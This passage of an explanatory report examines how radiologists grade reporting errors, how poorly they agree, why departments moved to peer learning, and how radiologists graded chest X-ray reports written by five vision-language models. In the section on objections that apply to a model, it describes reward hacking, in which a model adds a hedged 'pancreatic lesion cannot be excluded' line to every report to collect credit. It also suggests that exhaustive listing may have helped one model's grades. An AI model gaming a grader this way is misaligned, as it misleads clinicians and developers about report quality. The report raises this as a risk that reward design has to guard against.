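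Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, used a simulation to estimate how often a second reader who contradicts a first is right. The simulated radiologists sorted an abnormality, such as a torn knee ligament, into three grades, with error rates of 13–22% based on data from about 34,000 scans. When a reviewer said that the first radiologist had graded the abnormality one step too low, the reviewer was right 60% of the time, the first radiologist was right 34% of the time, and both were wrong 6% of the time. These percentages depend on the error rates chosen, and most of the authors work for a company that sells quality reviews. Still, a single radiologist's correction of a model's draft is weaker evidence than it looks.

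### How serious the discrepancy is

Bender and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, tested agreement on grades. They took 25 cases already flagged as discrepant from their department's quality database and removed the original reports and the names of the radiologists who wrote them. Then 21 subspecialist radiologists looked at the images, the reason for each scan and a description of the discrepancy, and gave a RADPEER score.

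Kappa was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). Many departments only look further into a case if it scores 3 or 4, so Bender and colleagues also combined scores 1 and 2 into one group and 3 and 4 into another, which raised kappa to 0.20. If half the scores fell in each group, a kappa of 0.20 would mean that two radiologists put a case in the same group 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement did not differ significantly by specialty.

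In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy. Brady's definition of an error relies on a consensus of peers, which these radiologists mostly couldn't reach. Part of their disagreement over grades was therefore disagreement over findings, because a radiologist who doesn't see the missed mass has no reason to grade the miss as serious.

Mucci and colleagues (2013) got a similar result in Britain. They collected 161 scored events from six meetings where radiologists discussed discrepancies, and the mean kappa was 0.17.

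Neither study quite measures how well radiologists agree on the harm an error could cause, which is what a reward designer would want to know. The two groups in Bender and colleagues' second analysis are based on the RADPEER score, which reflects blame, and radiologists might agree better on harm.

In a 2025 conference poster by Krimli, Shihata and colleagues from Jeddah, two radiologists independently applied the 2016 RADPEER scale to 70 discrepancies between residents' provisional reports and consultants' final ones. They disagreed on 14 cases, 9 of the 30 involving the brain and spine and 5 of the 40 involving the chest and abdomen. In one example, one radiologist gave early signs of a stroke a 3b and the other gave them a 2a. The poster describes all 14 as disagreements about clinical significance, but its breakdown suggests that in 8 of them the letters matched and only the numbers differed.

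The poster gives no kappa. A rough calculation for the letter alone gives about 0.6 if all 14 disagreements involved it and about 0.8 if only 6 did. (The poster reports 45 significant discrepancies overall but only 31 by body region. Either total gives about the same result.) Both kappa estimates are much higher than Bender's. But two radiologists in one city may share habits that 21 do not, and a consultant had already confirmed that each discrepancy was real.

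Other small groups have agreed well. *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* reports a kappa of 0.93 between consultants who scored discrepancies, and *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* reports 0.67 between two radiologists. Their samples included many easy cases. About three-quarters of the 2,326 musculoskeletal examinations had no clinically important discrepancy, and 46 of the 70 myeloma scans had no discrepancy at all. Much of the agreement could therefore come from recognising that two reports match. A severity grade is needed only when the reports differ, so Bender's sample is the closer match for a reward, although its results are discouraging.

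Some of the disagreement is systematic, because some radiologists are stricter than others. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites an institution where individual radiologists gave a RADPEER score of 2 in 0% to 7.3% of their reviews. *Attending Radiologist Variability and Its Effect on Radiology Resident Discrepancy Rates* found, over five years of residents' on-call reports, that the senior radiologists who checked them varied widely in how readily they recorded a significant discrepancy. In its simulations, this variation had a large effect on the residents' apparent error rates. If one radiologist grades model A and another grades model B, a difference in the grades could easily reflect the radiologists' strictness rather than the models' quality.

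### How many radiologists a reliable grade needs

If one radiologist's grade is mostly noise, the average of several will be less noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result from psychological testing, predicts how much less. If r is the reliability of one rater, the mean of k raters has reliability

R = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

Reliability here means the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the cases, with the rest coming from the raters. Solving for k gives

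k = R (1 − r) / (r (1 − R)).

A common minimum for research is R = 0.70. Putting in the mean kappa of 0.17 from the British meetings as r gives 0.70 × 0.83 / (0.17 × 0.30) = 11.4, so a department would need 12 radiologists to grade each discrepancy. The same calculation for the other kappas gives:

| Grades | κ, used as r | Raters for R = 0.70 | Raters for R = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADPEER, full scale (21 radiologists) | 0.11 | 19 | 73 |
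| British discrepancy meetings | 0.17 | 12 | 44 |
| RADPEER, two groups (21 radiologists) | 0.20 | 10 | 36 |
| RADPEER letter (2 radiologists, lower rough estimate) | 0.60 | 2 | 6 |

None of the studies made this calculation, and it rests on several assumptions. The biggest is that kappa can stand in for reliability, which is reasonable for two categories or for a weighted kappa on an ordered scale. An unweighted kappa on a scale with several grades counts even a one-grade difference as complete disagreement, so the real reliability may be higher than 0.11 and the real number of radiologists lower than 19. Sampling error is also large, and the confidence interval around 0.11 alone corresponds to a range of 13 to 37 radiologists.

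The formula also assumes that a mean grade makes sense, which it doesn't for RADPEER scores unless a developer first converts them into some measure of harm. Finally, it assumes that the raters are interchangeable and make independent mistakes. If all 12 know how the case turned out and overrate the miss because of it, their average grade will be very stable but still too high.

Even under generous assumptions, having 12 radiologists grade every report from the training run described in the first section would take about 240,000 hours, compared with 20,000 with one. Panels of this size are realistic only for a modest set of cases used to check or train an automatic grader.

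### How noisy grades limit any measured correlation

Developers usually validate an automatic score by correlating it with radiologists' grades. Noise in the grades lowers that correlation even if the score is perfect:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the grades)

A program that always gives the same pair of reports the same score has a reliability of 1, so its measured correlation with radiologists' grades cannot be expected to exceed √r, where r is the reliability of those grades. For one radiologist's grades, the limit is about 0.41 if r = 0.17 and 0.33 if r = 0.11. Averaging the grades of 12 radiologists, each with a reliability of 0.17, raises the limit to 0.84.

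This can make a good score look worse than a mediocre one. Suppose score A has a correlation of 0.35 with the grades of single radiologists, and score B has a correlation of 0.60 with the mean grades of 12. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.85 for A and 0.71 for B, so A is probably the better score. Anyone comparing two published correlations needs to know how many radiologists graded each case and how well they agreed.

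The ceiling also weakens the common claim that a score agrees with radiologists better than they agree with each other. Under the same assumptions, two radiologists with r = 0.17 would correlate at only 0.17, because both sets of grades are noisy. A consistent program could correlate with a radiologist at up to 0.41, because only the radiologist's grades are noisy. A program that reached 0.25 would therefore beat the radiologists' figure while tracking severity rather badly, at about 60% of its ceiling.

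The correction deals only with random noise. If radiologists share a bias, such as overrating whatever is easy to see in hindsight, a score with the same bias will correlate better with their grades than a score that measures harm correctly.

Disagreement about findings can also change which model looks best. Fytas and colleagues ranked a range of image classifiers and VLMs, first against labels from the images and then against labels from the reports. For effusion, on which readers agree, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation about 0.96). For atelectasis, the correlation was only about 0.21 among the fine-tuned VLMs, which included several of the best performers. A developer choosing between those models would get nearly unrelated rankings from the two sets of labels.

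### What raises agreement

Reducing the number of categories is the easiest step. It raised Bender and colleagues' kappa from 0.11 to 0.20 without changing what anyone had decided. Wei and colleagues offered their radiologists "agree all", "agree mostly" and "disagree", then merged the last two because the radiologists did not consistently separate them. In *Reliability of [18F]FDG PET/CT for post-treatment surveillance of non-small cell lung cancer* (2025), a three-point scale gave a kappa of 0.55, and a five-point scale with defined criteria, with its scores grouped as positive or negative, gave 0.61. The confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference could be chance.

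Merging categories has a price, because a reward may need the finer distinctions more than it needs a better kappa.

Training helps a little. The best evidence comes from pathology. In *Can we improve the diagnosis of invasion in encapsulated follicular-patterned thyroid tumors?* (2025), 211 participants classified 69 lesions before and after a lecture. Kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.25 with five possible answers and from 0.33 to 0.42 with two. Most of the gain remained in a third round. By the Spearman–Brown formula, going from 0.20 to 0.25 would reduce the panel needed for a reliability of 0.70 from 10 people to 7, which is enough to justify a lecture. Written definitions and examples should help in a similar way, particularly for catch-all labels such as "pleural other", but they don't guarantee agreement among people with different training. For example, Lung-RADS is a written scale that sorts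 lung screening scans into categories for follow-up. In *Interobserver Variability in Lung-RADS Categorization Between Tertiary and Non-Tertiary Hospitals* (2026), kappa was 0.82 between readings from a specialist hospital and those of a thoracic radiologist, but about 0.3 in comparisons involving readings from non-specialist hospitals.

The radiologist who settled disagreements for Fytas and colleagues thought that many of them came from not knowing the patient's history. Without it, one reader might write "opacity" where another commits to "consolidation". In the CheXthought data, however, Sharma and colleagues found that readers who referred to the clinical context were only 1.4 percentage points closer to the original report, on average, than readers of the same image who did not. Their agreement with the report was higher on 29% of images and lower on 27%. This comparison measures agreement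 with the report, and some readers may have used the context without mentioning it. Context probably matters more for grades, as it did for the 80-year-old man with the lung nodule.

Adjudication, in which a senior radiologist decides the contested cases, produces one label per case without requiring the readers to agree, so on hard cases the label is one person's opinion. Fytas and colleagues tried to reproduce the adjudicated labels in the Cambridge data with simple rules. Counting a finding as present if either reader had marked it matched the adjudicator with a kappa of about 0.90 for both atelectasis and consolidation. Requiring both readers to have marked it gave only 0.21 for atelectasis. When the readers disagreed, this adjudicator nearly always sided with the one who had marked the finding. A model trained to match such labels would lose reward for omitting findings that one of two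 consultants did not see, and would learn to report more of them.

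## Why many departments stopped scoring errors

A RADPEER score can affect a radiologist's career. American hospitals must collect data on each doctor's performance and use them when deciding whether the doctor may continue practising there. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) explains that these data can include error rates from scored peer review. The scores come from colleagues, whose own reports will also be reviewed. In 2020, a summit sponsored by the American College of Radiology and new standards from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists both opposed scoring, partly because of how radiologists behaved under it. Only some of the objections apply to a training reward, because a VLM has no career to protect.

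### How radiologists responded to scoring

Some reviewers gave good scores to reports they disagreed with. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, a pilot study at outpatient clinics in Edmonton, Canada, cites a children's hospital where some reviewers gave a report a 1, for agreement, and then criticised it in the comments.

Reluctance to criticise colleagues is also one of the pilot study's explanations for why scored review finds so many fewer errors than blinded research. The gap may also arise because research samples contain more abnormal scans and researchers ask about more findings than an everyday report covers. Doctors in other specialties can be reluctant too. At the Stanford children's hospital where Sandborg and colleagues work, review committees from different specialties blamed one another for errors, and their members hesitated to hold colleagues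 in their own specialty responsible.

Other reviewers skipped cases. In Edmonton, ten radiologists volunteered to review cases that software picked at random, but they left 24% undone, and one of them left 74% of theirs. Missing images and other technical faults explain some of this. Under RADPEER, too, a busy radiologist can leave an old scan unscored, and this probably happens most often with complex scans.

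Even a conscientious reviewer will find little in a random sample. In most of the scored programmes that the pilot study compares, reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 0.2–0.8% of cases. At those rates, a department needs between 125 and 500 reviews to find one serious discrepancy. Itri and colleagues compared a year of random review in an abdominal imaging department with a year in which its radiologists submitted errors they had come across. The results, according to Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*, were:

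| | Random review | Submitted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Nearly 1,700 | 190 |
| Minor discrepancies | 44 | 60 |
| Significant discrepancies | 0 | 94 |
| Major discrepancies | 0 | 36 |

Radiologists submitted the 190 cases because they had noticed an error, so the table can't be used to compare error rates. Much of the gap arises because serious errors are rare. If the department read 50,000 scans in the year (an invented figure), 130 serious errors would be one in 385, and a random 1,700 scans would contain only four or five. Finding none could be due to bad luck or lenient reviewers. The department also scored the submitted cases, so it could find serious errors just by changing how it collected cases, without giving up scoring.

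### The move to peer learning

The summit took place at Harvard Medical School in January 2020. *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Larson, Broder et al., 2020) reports the summit's conclusion that, nearly 20 years after its introduction, score-based peer review had not been shown to meaningfully affect radiologists' performance or to measure it validly. This doesn't show that scoring has no effect, but it was a harsh judgement from a summit sponsored by the College, which runs RADPEER.

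The summit recommended peer learning instead. Radiologists look out for instructive cases, give each other individual feedback and discuss the cases at conferences. They describe the lesson in each case rather than grading the error, and the department keeps the records away from anyone who evaluates individual radiologists. This is meant to bring errors into the open. Sharpe argues in *Building a Culture of Quality Improvement* that a department cannot understand its errors unless people reveal them.

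People do reveal more errors when departments stop scoring them. *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review* reports that submissions at one practice rose from 3 discrepancies a month to 36 "learning opportunities" after the switch. The number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5 to 35, and improvement projects rose from 5 to 61 over the study periods. A learning opportunity is a broader category than a discrepancy, though, and these figures measure activity. They don't show whether the radiologists went on to make fewer errors, and the summit had criticized scoring for lacking the same evidence.

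By early 2022, peer learning was common, at least among radiologists who answered a survey about it. For *Current State of Peer Learning in Radiology* (2023), Sharpe, Tarrant and colleagues emailed 20,850 members of the American College of Radiology. Of the 1,153 who replied, 53% used peer learning and 29% did not. Their margin of error of 2.9 percentage points covers only random sampling error. Response bias is a larger concern, because only 6% replied and people who like peer learning may have been more likely to do so. A department that uses peer learning may also still score some cases, so the 53% figure does not measure how many had stopped scoring.

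Much of this evidence comes from advocates. Lane Donnelly, for example, co-wrote the summit report, the survey and Sandborg and colleagues' paper.

### Britain's change of position

The Royal College of Radiologists suggested its 0-to-3 scale for departmental discrepancy meetings in 2007, but by January 2020 it was advising against using scores there. Its *Standards for radiology events and learning meetings* (2020) describes scoring as "a judgemental exercise" that adds nothing to learning and can feed a culture of blame. The College also wanted departments to discuss "good spots", in which a radiologist caught something that others might easily have overlooked, and a scale that starts at "no error" has no score for these.

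Under the firmer 2026 consultation draft, departments would never score or grade cases at these meetings, and would refuse to share the meetings' records with any investigation or performance review. But the Royal College of Radiologists has not abolished error rates. The draft treats monitoring of individuals as a task for hospital governance, and notes that hospitals increasingly expect error rates from the companies that report scans for them remotely.

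The draft does let departments sort cases by type, whereas the 2020 standards discouraged categories as well as scores. It has seven types for events involving AI:

| AI event type | What happened | Who was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI miss | The AI failed to detect a finding that was present | The AI |
| AI false positive | The AI flagged a finding that was absent or not clinically significant | The AI |
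| AI-assisted detection | The AI identified a finding that the radiologist had initially missed | The radiologist, at first |
| Appropriate AI override | The radiologist rejected an incorrect suggestion | The AI |
| Inappropriate AI override | The radiologist rejected a correct suggestion | The radiologist |
| Automation bias event | The AI's output unduly influenced the radiologist | Usually both |
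| Workflow or integration issue | The tool caused a problem in the process or the display | Possibly nobody |

For each case, the department would also record the tool's version, its output, what the radiologist did and whether the output influenced the decision. This record is more useful to a developer than a RADPEER score alone, because it separates the model's mistake from the radiologist's response to it.

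The types have some gaps as training labels. An overlooked tension pneumothorax and an overlooked old rib fracture are both an "AI miss". "AI false positive" combines invented findings with real but trivial ones, which should receive very different rewards. A pneumothorax reported on the wrong side has no type of its own. These gaps are understandable because the draft does not yet cover generative AI that helps to write reports, but a department that applied the types to VLM drafts would run into all of them.

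The draft still requires judgements of severity. It asks departments to report "significant" AI errors to the vendor and to the hospital's clinical safety officer, but provides no scale for deciding which errors are significant.

The Royal College of Radiologists does not appear to have published a final 2026 edition of its standards. In June its website still listed the 2020 standards as current but under review. By November the draft was no longer among the open consultations on its *Standards and guidance consultations* page.

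### The case for keeping scores

In the United States, the American College of Radiology is combining the two approaches. In June 2026 it announced RADPEER QI, a replacement for RADPEER due to launch that summer. RADPEER QI "preserves trusted peer-review workflows", which presumably includes the scores, and adds tools for tracking learning opportunities and running case conferences. The login page, *Next-Generation Peer Review with Peer Learning*, still described the launch as forthcoming in July.

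One reason to keep scores is accreditation. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to evaluate each doctor's performance continuously, and a RADPEER summary is convenient evidence for an inspector. But hospitals can comply without scores, because the Joint Commission leaves the details of peer review to them. The abdominal imaging department in *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* reports that its peer learning system meets the requirements of the Joint Commission, the American College of Radiology and others.

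A better reason is that patients need protection from the occasional radiologist who makes far too many errors. Peer learning is not designed to find such a person, because it depends on which cases people choose to submit. But scored review is also bad at this, and Sandborg and colleagues describe finding an outlier this way as exceedingly rare. As a rough calculation, suppose colleagues review 200 of a radiologist's reports in a year and give 0.42% of them a 3 or 4, the rate in the large private practice described earlier. A typical radiologist would receive 0.84 such scores a year on average, and one with twice the error rate would receive 1.68. If the department investigated everyone with two or more, it would catch about half of the radiologists with twice the error rate, along with about a fifth of the typical ones.

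Sandborg and colleagues' hospital handles concerns about a doctor's competence separately. Its learning committees review about 207 cases a year, and two to four times a year a case raises such concerns and a small panel examines that doctor's work in depth.

Some radiologists saw value in being scored. In an anonymous survey of the 57 whose reports were reviewed in Edmonton, 88% called the process worthwhile and 79% thought their scores appropriate. However, only 12 of the 1,705 reviews had recorded a discrepancy, so few of these radiologists had received a bad score.

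Hospitals will soon face similar questions about AI. *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the American College of Radiology launched a programme to evaluate how facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with 10 pilot sites in 2027. A facility can hardly monitor a model without measuring how often and how badly it errs.

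### Which objections apply to a model

The objection about blame mostly does not apply when a program scores a model's drafts, because the model has no reputation to protect by withholding its worst cases and the program has no working relationship to preserve.

Blame is also a problem when the grades come from hospitals that use the model. Once a radiologist signs a draft, they share responsibility for any error in it. Three of the seven British event types record a mistake by the radiologist, and anyone who logs an automation bias event is reporting either themselves or a colleague. A developer who collects severity grades on signed reports should therefore expect much the same leniency as in RADPEER. The developer could avoid most of it by having outside radiologists grade drafts that were never used for patient care. Companies that grade their own models also have a commercial reason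 to be lenient.

The complaint that scoring brought no measurable improvement doesn't apply to models either. A radiologist can ignore a score, and only 26% of those in Edmonton reported that the reviews had led them to read up on something or take a course. In GRPO, any score above or below the group's average changes the model. This makes gaming the score a greater danger than it was with radiologists, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

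If a grader gives credit whenever a report mentions a mass found in the reference report, and treats cautious wording as harmless, a model could add "a small pancreatic lesion cannot be excluded" to every abdominal CT report. It would gain credit on the few scans with a mass and lose nothing on the rest, while doctors would learn to ignore the sentence. This is called reward hacking: the reward rises without the result it was supposed to measure. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the sentence only has to appear by chance in one draft to be rewarded.

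The sampling problem also applies to training. Only 33 of the 97,651 X-rays in Huang and colleagues' test showed an unexpected pneumothorax that radiologists treated as urgent. A random sample of 154,000 training X-rays from the same source would include about 52. Even a very large penalty for missing one could affect training on those 52 images at most. Developers can collect such cases deliberately, as Itri and colleagues' department did. But a model trained mostly on abnormal X-rays may start to report pneumothoraxes that aren't there, so the collection also needs normal X-rays that are easy to mistake for abnormal ones, such as those with skin folds.

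A single score loses as much detail when it trains a model as when it grades a radiologist. The Edmonton reviewers gave scores of 3 or 4 both to a missed stable, calcified lesion in a shoulder blade and to missed signs of poor blood flow to the heart. Standard GRPO uses one score for a whole report, so if a draft finds a dangerous mass but invents a fracture, training makes both sentences more likely or both less likely. Peer learning replaces the score with a written description, which GRPO cannot use directly. A developer could still use a radiologist's corrected report for supervised training, which needs no score. For reinforcement learning, it would help to record each error's type, finding and severity separately, so that the developer can later change how much each one counts without asking radiologists to regrade the reports.

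Separating learning from evaluation is worth copying, though for a different reason. Hospitals keep learning cases away from managers so that radiologists will keep submitting them. A developer needs separate cases, and preferably a separate grader, to decide whether a model is fit for release, because training may have inflated the score used as the reward. Scoring also suits this decision much better than it suits judging radiologists, because a developer can have 10,000 drafts from the same version of a model graded. At the rates used above, an average model would make about 42 serious errors in those drafts and a model with twice the error rate would make about 84, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

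## What radiologists find when they grade reports written by models

Researchers now grade models with RADPEER, a scale that many radiology departments are giving up for their own staff. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, published in June 2026, three chest radiologists used it to score reports by five VLMs and by a hospital's own radiologists on the same X-rays. The worst grade is 3b, for a clinically significant miss that most radiologists would have avoided. The best model received it less than half as often as the hospital radiologists, and the worst model received it three times as often as they did.

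### Five models and the radiologists on the same X-rays

The X-rays came from the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital. Of 1,037 adults who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan there, the researchers kept 478 who had come in with a fever or a respiratory symptom such as breathlessness. Only 16% of these patients' CT scans were normal.

Each model received one frontal X-ray, with no medical history or earlier images. Each grader reviewed the X-ray and all six reports for that patient, in random order and without knowing the source of each report. Three graders assessed the reports for 478 patients, giving 1,434 grades for each source. The graders worked from the X-rays, and the CT review came later, so a grade of 3b means the report conflicted with the grader's own reading of the X-ray.

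AIRead comes from the Korean company Soombit.ai, MedGemma from Google DeepMind, MAIRA-2 from Microsoft Research, MedVersa from Harvard and Lingshu from Alibaba. The results were:

| Source | 3b | 2b or 3b | Usable with minor edits at most | Usable as written | Clear language | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 82.9% | 10 |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 78.1% | 5 |
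| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 69.7% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 78.4% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 88.4% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 88.0% | 32 |

The clarity of a report's language did not indicate its accuracy. The two models whose language graders most often rated as clear, MedVersa and Lingshu, also received the most 3b grades. Lingshu's report on a 26-year-old man with chest pain omitted a large right-sided pneumothorax.

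The ranking depends on whether one counts every clinically significant miss or only the inexcusable ones. On 3b grades alone, MedGemma did slightly worse than the radiologists. With 2b grades included, it did slightly better, though that difference could be chance. Including 2b grades also narrows AIRead's lead over the radiologists, from 62% fewer 3b grades to 33% fewer 2b and 3b grades combined. The combined count is the better guide for a training reward because it reflects harm rather than blame.

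### Missed and invented findings

The study's graders marked a "hallucination" when a report contained information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan, a measurement in centimetres or a reference to the patient's history. By that definition, they marked hallucinations in 17.4% of ratings for MAIRA-2, 12.3% for MedVersa, 11.0% for Lingshu, 5.4% for MedGemma and 0.3% for AIRead. Invented findings counted as false positives instead, such as a breathing tube that Lingshu reported in a 66-year-old woman who had none.

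The CT scans give a better idea of invented findings. After the grading, chest radiologists checked each scan for a fixed list of abnormalities, and a program extracted the same abnormalities from the reports. For the radiologists and the two models with the fewest 3b grades, the counts were:

| Finding on CT | Patients with it | Found by radiologists / AIRead / MedGemma | Patients without it | Wrongly reported by radiologists / AIRead / MedGemma |
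|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 156 / 200 / 197 | 221 | 33 / 65 / 116 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 / 138 / 145 | 276 | 7 / 22 / 69 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 / 41 / 30 | 366 | 11 / 46 / 63 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 / 65 / 55 | 403 | 7 / 89 / 76 |
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 7 / 7 / 2 | 469 | 1 / 0 / 9 |

AIRead found more abnormalities than the radiologists did, but it also reported more that weren't there. It found 51 more effusions and falsely reported 15 more, which looks like a good trade. The trade is doubtful for nodules, where it found 18 more but falsely reported 35 more. Part of AIRead's lead therefore comes from reporting findings more readily. The counts exaggerate the misses, because CT shows small nodules and thin layers of fluid that no one could see on an X-ray. They may also exaggerate the radiologists' misses in particular, because an emergency radiologist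 writing five words may see an enlarged heart and not think it worth mentioning.

RADPEER is poorly suited to catching invented findings. The graders' instructions described a 2 as an "understandable" miss and a 3 as an "unacceptable" one, with no separate grade for reporting too much. MedGemma's reports mentioned lung opacity in 116 patients who had none on CT, or 24% of the study's patients, yet only 16.8% of its grades were 3b for any reason. The graders can't have treated all of those opacities as serious errors. Some may have looked real on the X-ray, and the program may have counted some hedged mentions as positive.

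MedGemma's habit of listing many possibilities probably helped it too. For the young man with the large pneumothorax, it mentioned the pneumothorax but described the collapsed lung beside it as a mass, infection, fluid or consolidation. The researchers think this exhaustive style did well under RADPEER but made the reports less useful. A model trained on RADPEER grades could be expected to develop the same style.

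### Why the radiologists' own reports did so badly

In the large private practice described earlier, routine peer review gave 0.42% of reports a score of 3 or 4. The Seoul radiologists received a 3b, a narrower category, in 13.9% of ratings. This rate is 33 times as high, but it doesn't show that the Seoul radiologists were 33 times worse.

The patients account for some of the gap. All of them were ill enough for a doctor to order a same-day CT scan, and 84% of those scans were abnormal. If 20% of patients in routine review have an abnormality (an invented figure) and serious misses happen only in such patients, case mix would explain a factor of about four. A difference in leniency could account for the remaining factor of eight, which matches the gap between the private practice and the outside experts in *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, although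 this is only a rough calculation.

The grading method probably made the Seoul graders even stricter. In routine review, a colleague sees one old report, but these graders had six reports on the same X-ray. If one mentioned a small effusion in the left lung base, the grader would look there and notice that the other five had left it out. The radiologists' five-word reports were especially vulnerable to this.

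Inexperience is a less likely explanation. Residents wrote most of the reports for the first two years, and 13.3% of the grades on those reports were 3b. Board-certified radiologists wrote the later reports, and 15.8% of the grades on those were 3b. They were covering emergency shifts on top of their usual work during a national strike by junior doctors, so fatigue may have cancelled out the benefit of experience. Some of the radiologists may have finalised the X-ray report after seeing the CT, which would have biased the results in their favour.

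At the other extreme, Topff and colleagues had commercial AI software check 25,104 chest X-rays from two institutions after radiologists had signed the reports, and found clinically relevant misses in 0.1%. This figure is a minimum, because the software can reveal only the misses it detects. Neither 0.1% nor 13.9% is the true error rate of radiologists. The Seoul study is a good measure of how report sources differ when the same graders assess them on the same patients.

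### How far the graders agreed, and who designed the study

The three graders agreed about as well as expected from earlier research on severity grades, or slightly better. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 for whether a report deserved a 3b. Agreement was highest on reports by Lingshu (0.47), whose errors were often glaring, lower on reports written by radiologists (0.21), and close to zero on those by AIRead (0.07).

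With a low kappa, the headline rates depend heavily on how one combines the grades. If p is the share of grades that are 3b, then the probability that a second grader gives a 3b when the first has done so is

p + κ(1 − p).

This figure is about 12% for AIRead (0.053 + 0.069 × 0.947), 32% for the radiologists, and 70% for Lingshu. When one grader thought AIRead had made a serious and inexcusable error, another grader usually disagreed.

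The same formula gives the number of times that two graders both gave a 3b to the same report: 9 for AIRead and 64 for the radiologists. (A report with three 3b grades counts as three such pairs.) From these, one can work out a range for the number of reports that had a majority for 3b, which the study does not give:

| Share with a 3b | AIRead | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Of all 1,434 grades | 5.3% | 13.9% |
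| Of 478 reports, from at least one grader | 14–15% | 28–33% |
| Of 478 reports, from at least two graders | 0.6–1.9% | 4.6–13.4% |

AIRead performs best under every rule, so the result is more convincing than one would expect from its kappa. But a developer could truthfully advertise a serious error rate of 15% or of less than 2% from the same grades, depending on the rule. Testers should choose the rule before anyone grades a report.

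Two of the authors have a stake in the winning model. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* discloses that Saehoon Kim is Soombit.ai's chief technical officer, Hyungjin Kim is its medical director, and both own shares. As co-senior authors, they had primary roles in the study's concept and methods, but they took no part in managing or analysing the data. Woo Hyeon Lim, who has no tie to the company, did that work independently and was also one of the graders. The authors declared no funding.

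Several choices in the study favored AIRead, though nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the grades. AIRead was trained on about 14 million X-rays, many of them from Korean hospitals, and it wrote in a short style close to the local one. MAIRA-2 can use a side view, earlier X-rays and the reason for the scan, but the researchers gave it none of these. They used the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma because the larger version that accepts images was not yet available, and they prompted it with only "Describe this X-ray". The study is therefore better evidence that a model's reports can match or beat those of emergency radiologists than it is about which developer has the best model.

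The differences in length also weakened the blinding. A grader could easily tell a 275-word report with disclaimers from a radiologist's, and one grader consistently marked down MedGemma's language. AIRead's reports were much harder to tell from the radiologists', so the comparison between those two, which matters most, was also the best blinded.

### Other models against human reports

AIRead clearly outperformed radiologists, but that result is not typical. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable* describes a study in which seven chest radiologists judged reports by KARA-CXR, another Soombit.ai model. ReachMD, summarising what appears to be the same study, says 88.4% of the model's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' were acceptable with at most minor edits. The model did worse when the graders asked whether a report was acceptable without any change. The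 radiologists' reports did better in this study than in Seoul, where the figure was 74.3%, probably because the cases included health check-ups and outpatients.

A systematic review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, covers another chest X-ray study, with 8,580 ratings each for the model's reports and the radiologists'. Graders accepted 70.5% of the model's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They marked false findings in 11.3% of the model's reports and 9.7% of the radiologists', and missed findings in 18.5% and 17.8%. The radiologists' acceptance rate is almost the same as in Seoul, which suggests that their low rate there was not an anomaly.

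The review also describes a study that asked graders which report they preferred. At least half the graders judged the model's report to be as good as the clinician's or better in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. Both kinds of report contained clinically significant errors. Preferences are quick to collect, but they don't show whether the preferred report was safe.

Outside chest X-rays, *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis* tested reports on coronary angiograms, which are X-ray films of the heart's arteries. Two readers judged reports one at a time, without knowing whether the model or the doctor who did the procedure had written them. They found 24% of the model's reports unacceptable, against 12% of the doctors'. They flagged invented findings in 17% of the model's reports and 14% of the doctors', a difference that could easily be chance,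 so invented findings do not explain the gap. The unacceptable reports had almost always missed a serious narrowing near the start of a main artery. In those segments, the model's cut-off for reporting a narrowing favoured avoiding false alarms over catching every case, so a different cut-off might have produced a different kind of failure.

### Drafts that a radiologist has checked

When a hospital uses a model for drafting, patients receive a report that a radiologist has edited. Studies of drafting tools grade that final report. The largest is Aidoc's study of First Read, with more than 20,000 cases, and it is also the only one here that includes CT. The results, again with radiologists blinded to which reports had started from a draft, were:

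| | CT with draft | CT without | Chest X-ray with draft | Chest X-ray without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with report | 97.0% | 94.5% | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Discrepancy likely to matter | 2.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

Imaging Technology News describes the CT improvement as a 45% reduction in important discrepancies, or two fewer per 100 reports. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because it would be more than five standard errors if the cases were divided evenly among the four groups.

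How cases came to have a draft matters much more. If radiologists could choose when to use First Read, they might have used it for straightforward scans and not for complicated ones, which would make the drafts look beneficial even if they did nothing. Random assignment would rule this out. Aidoc does not appear to have published a full paper on these results yet, so they deserve less weight than their sample size would otherwise justify.

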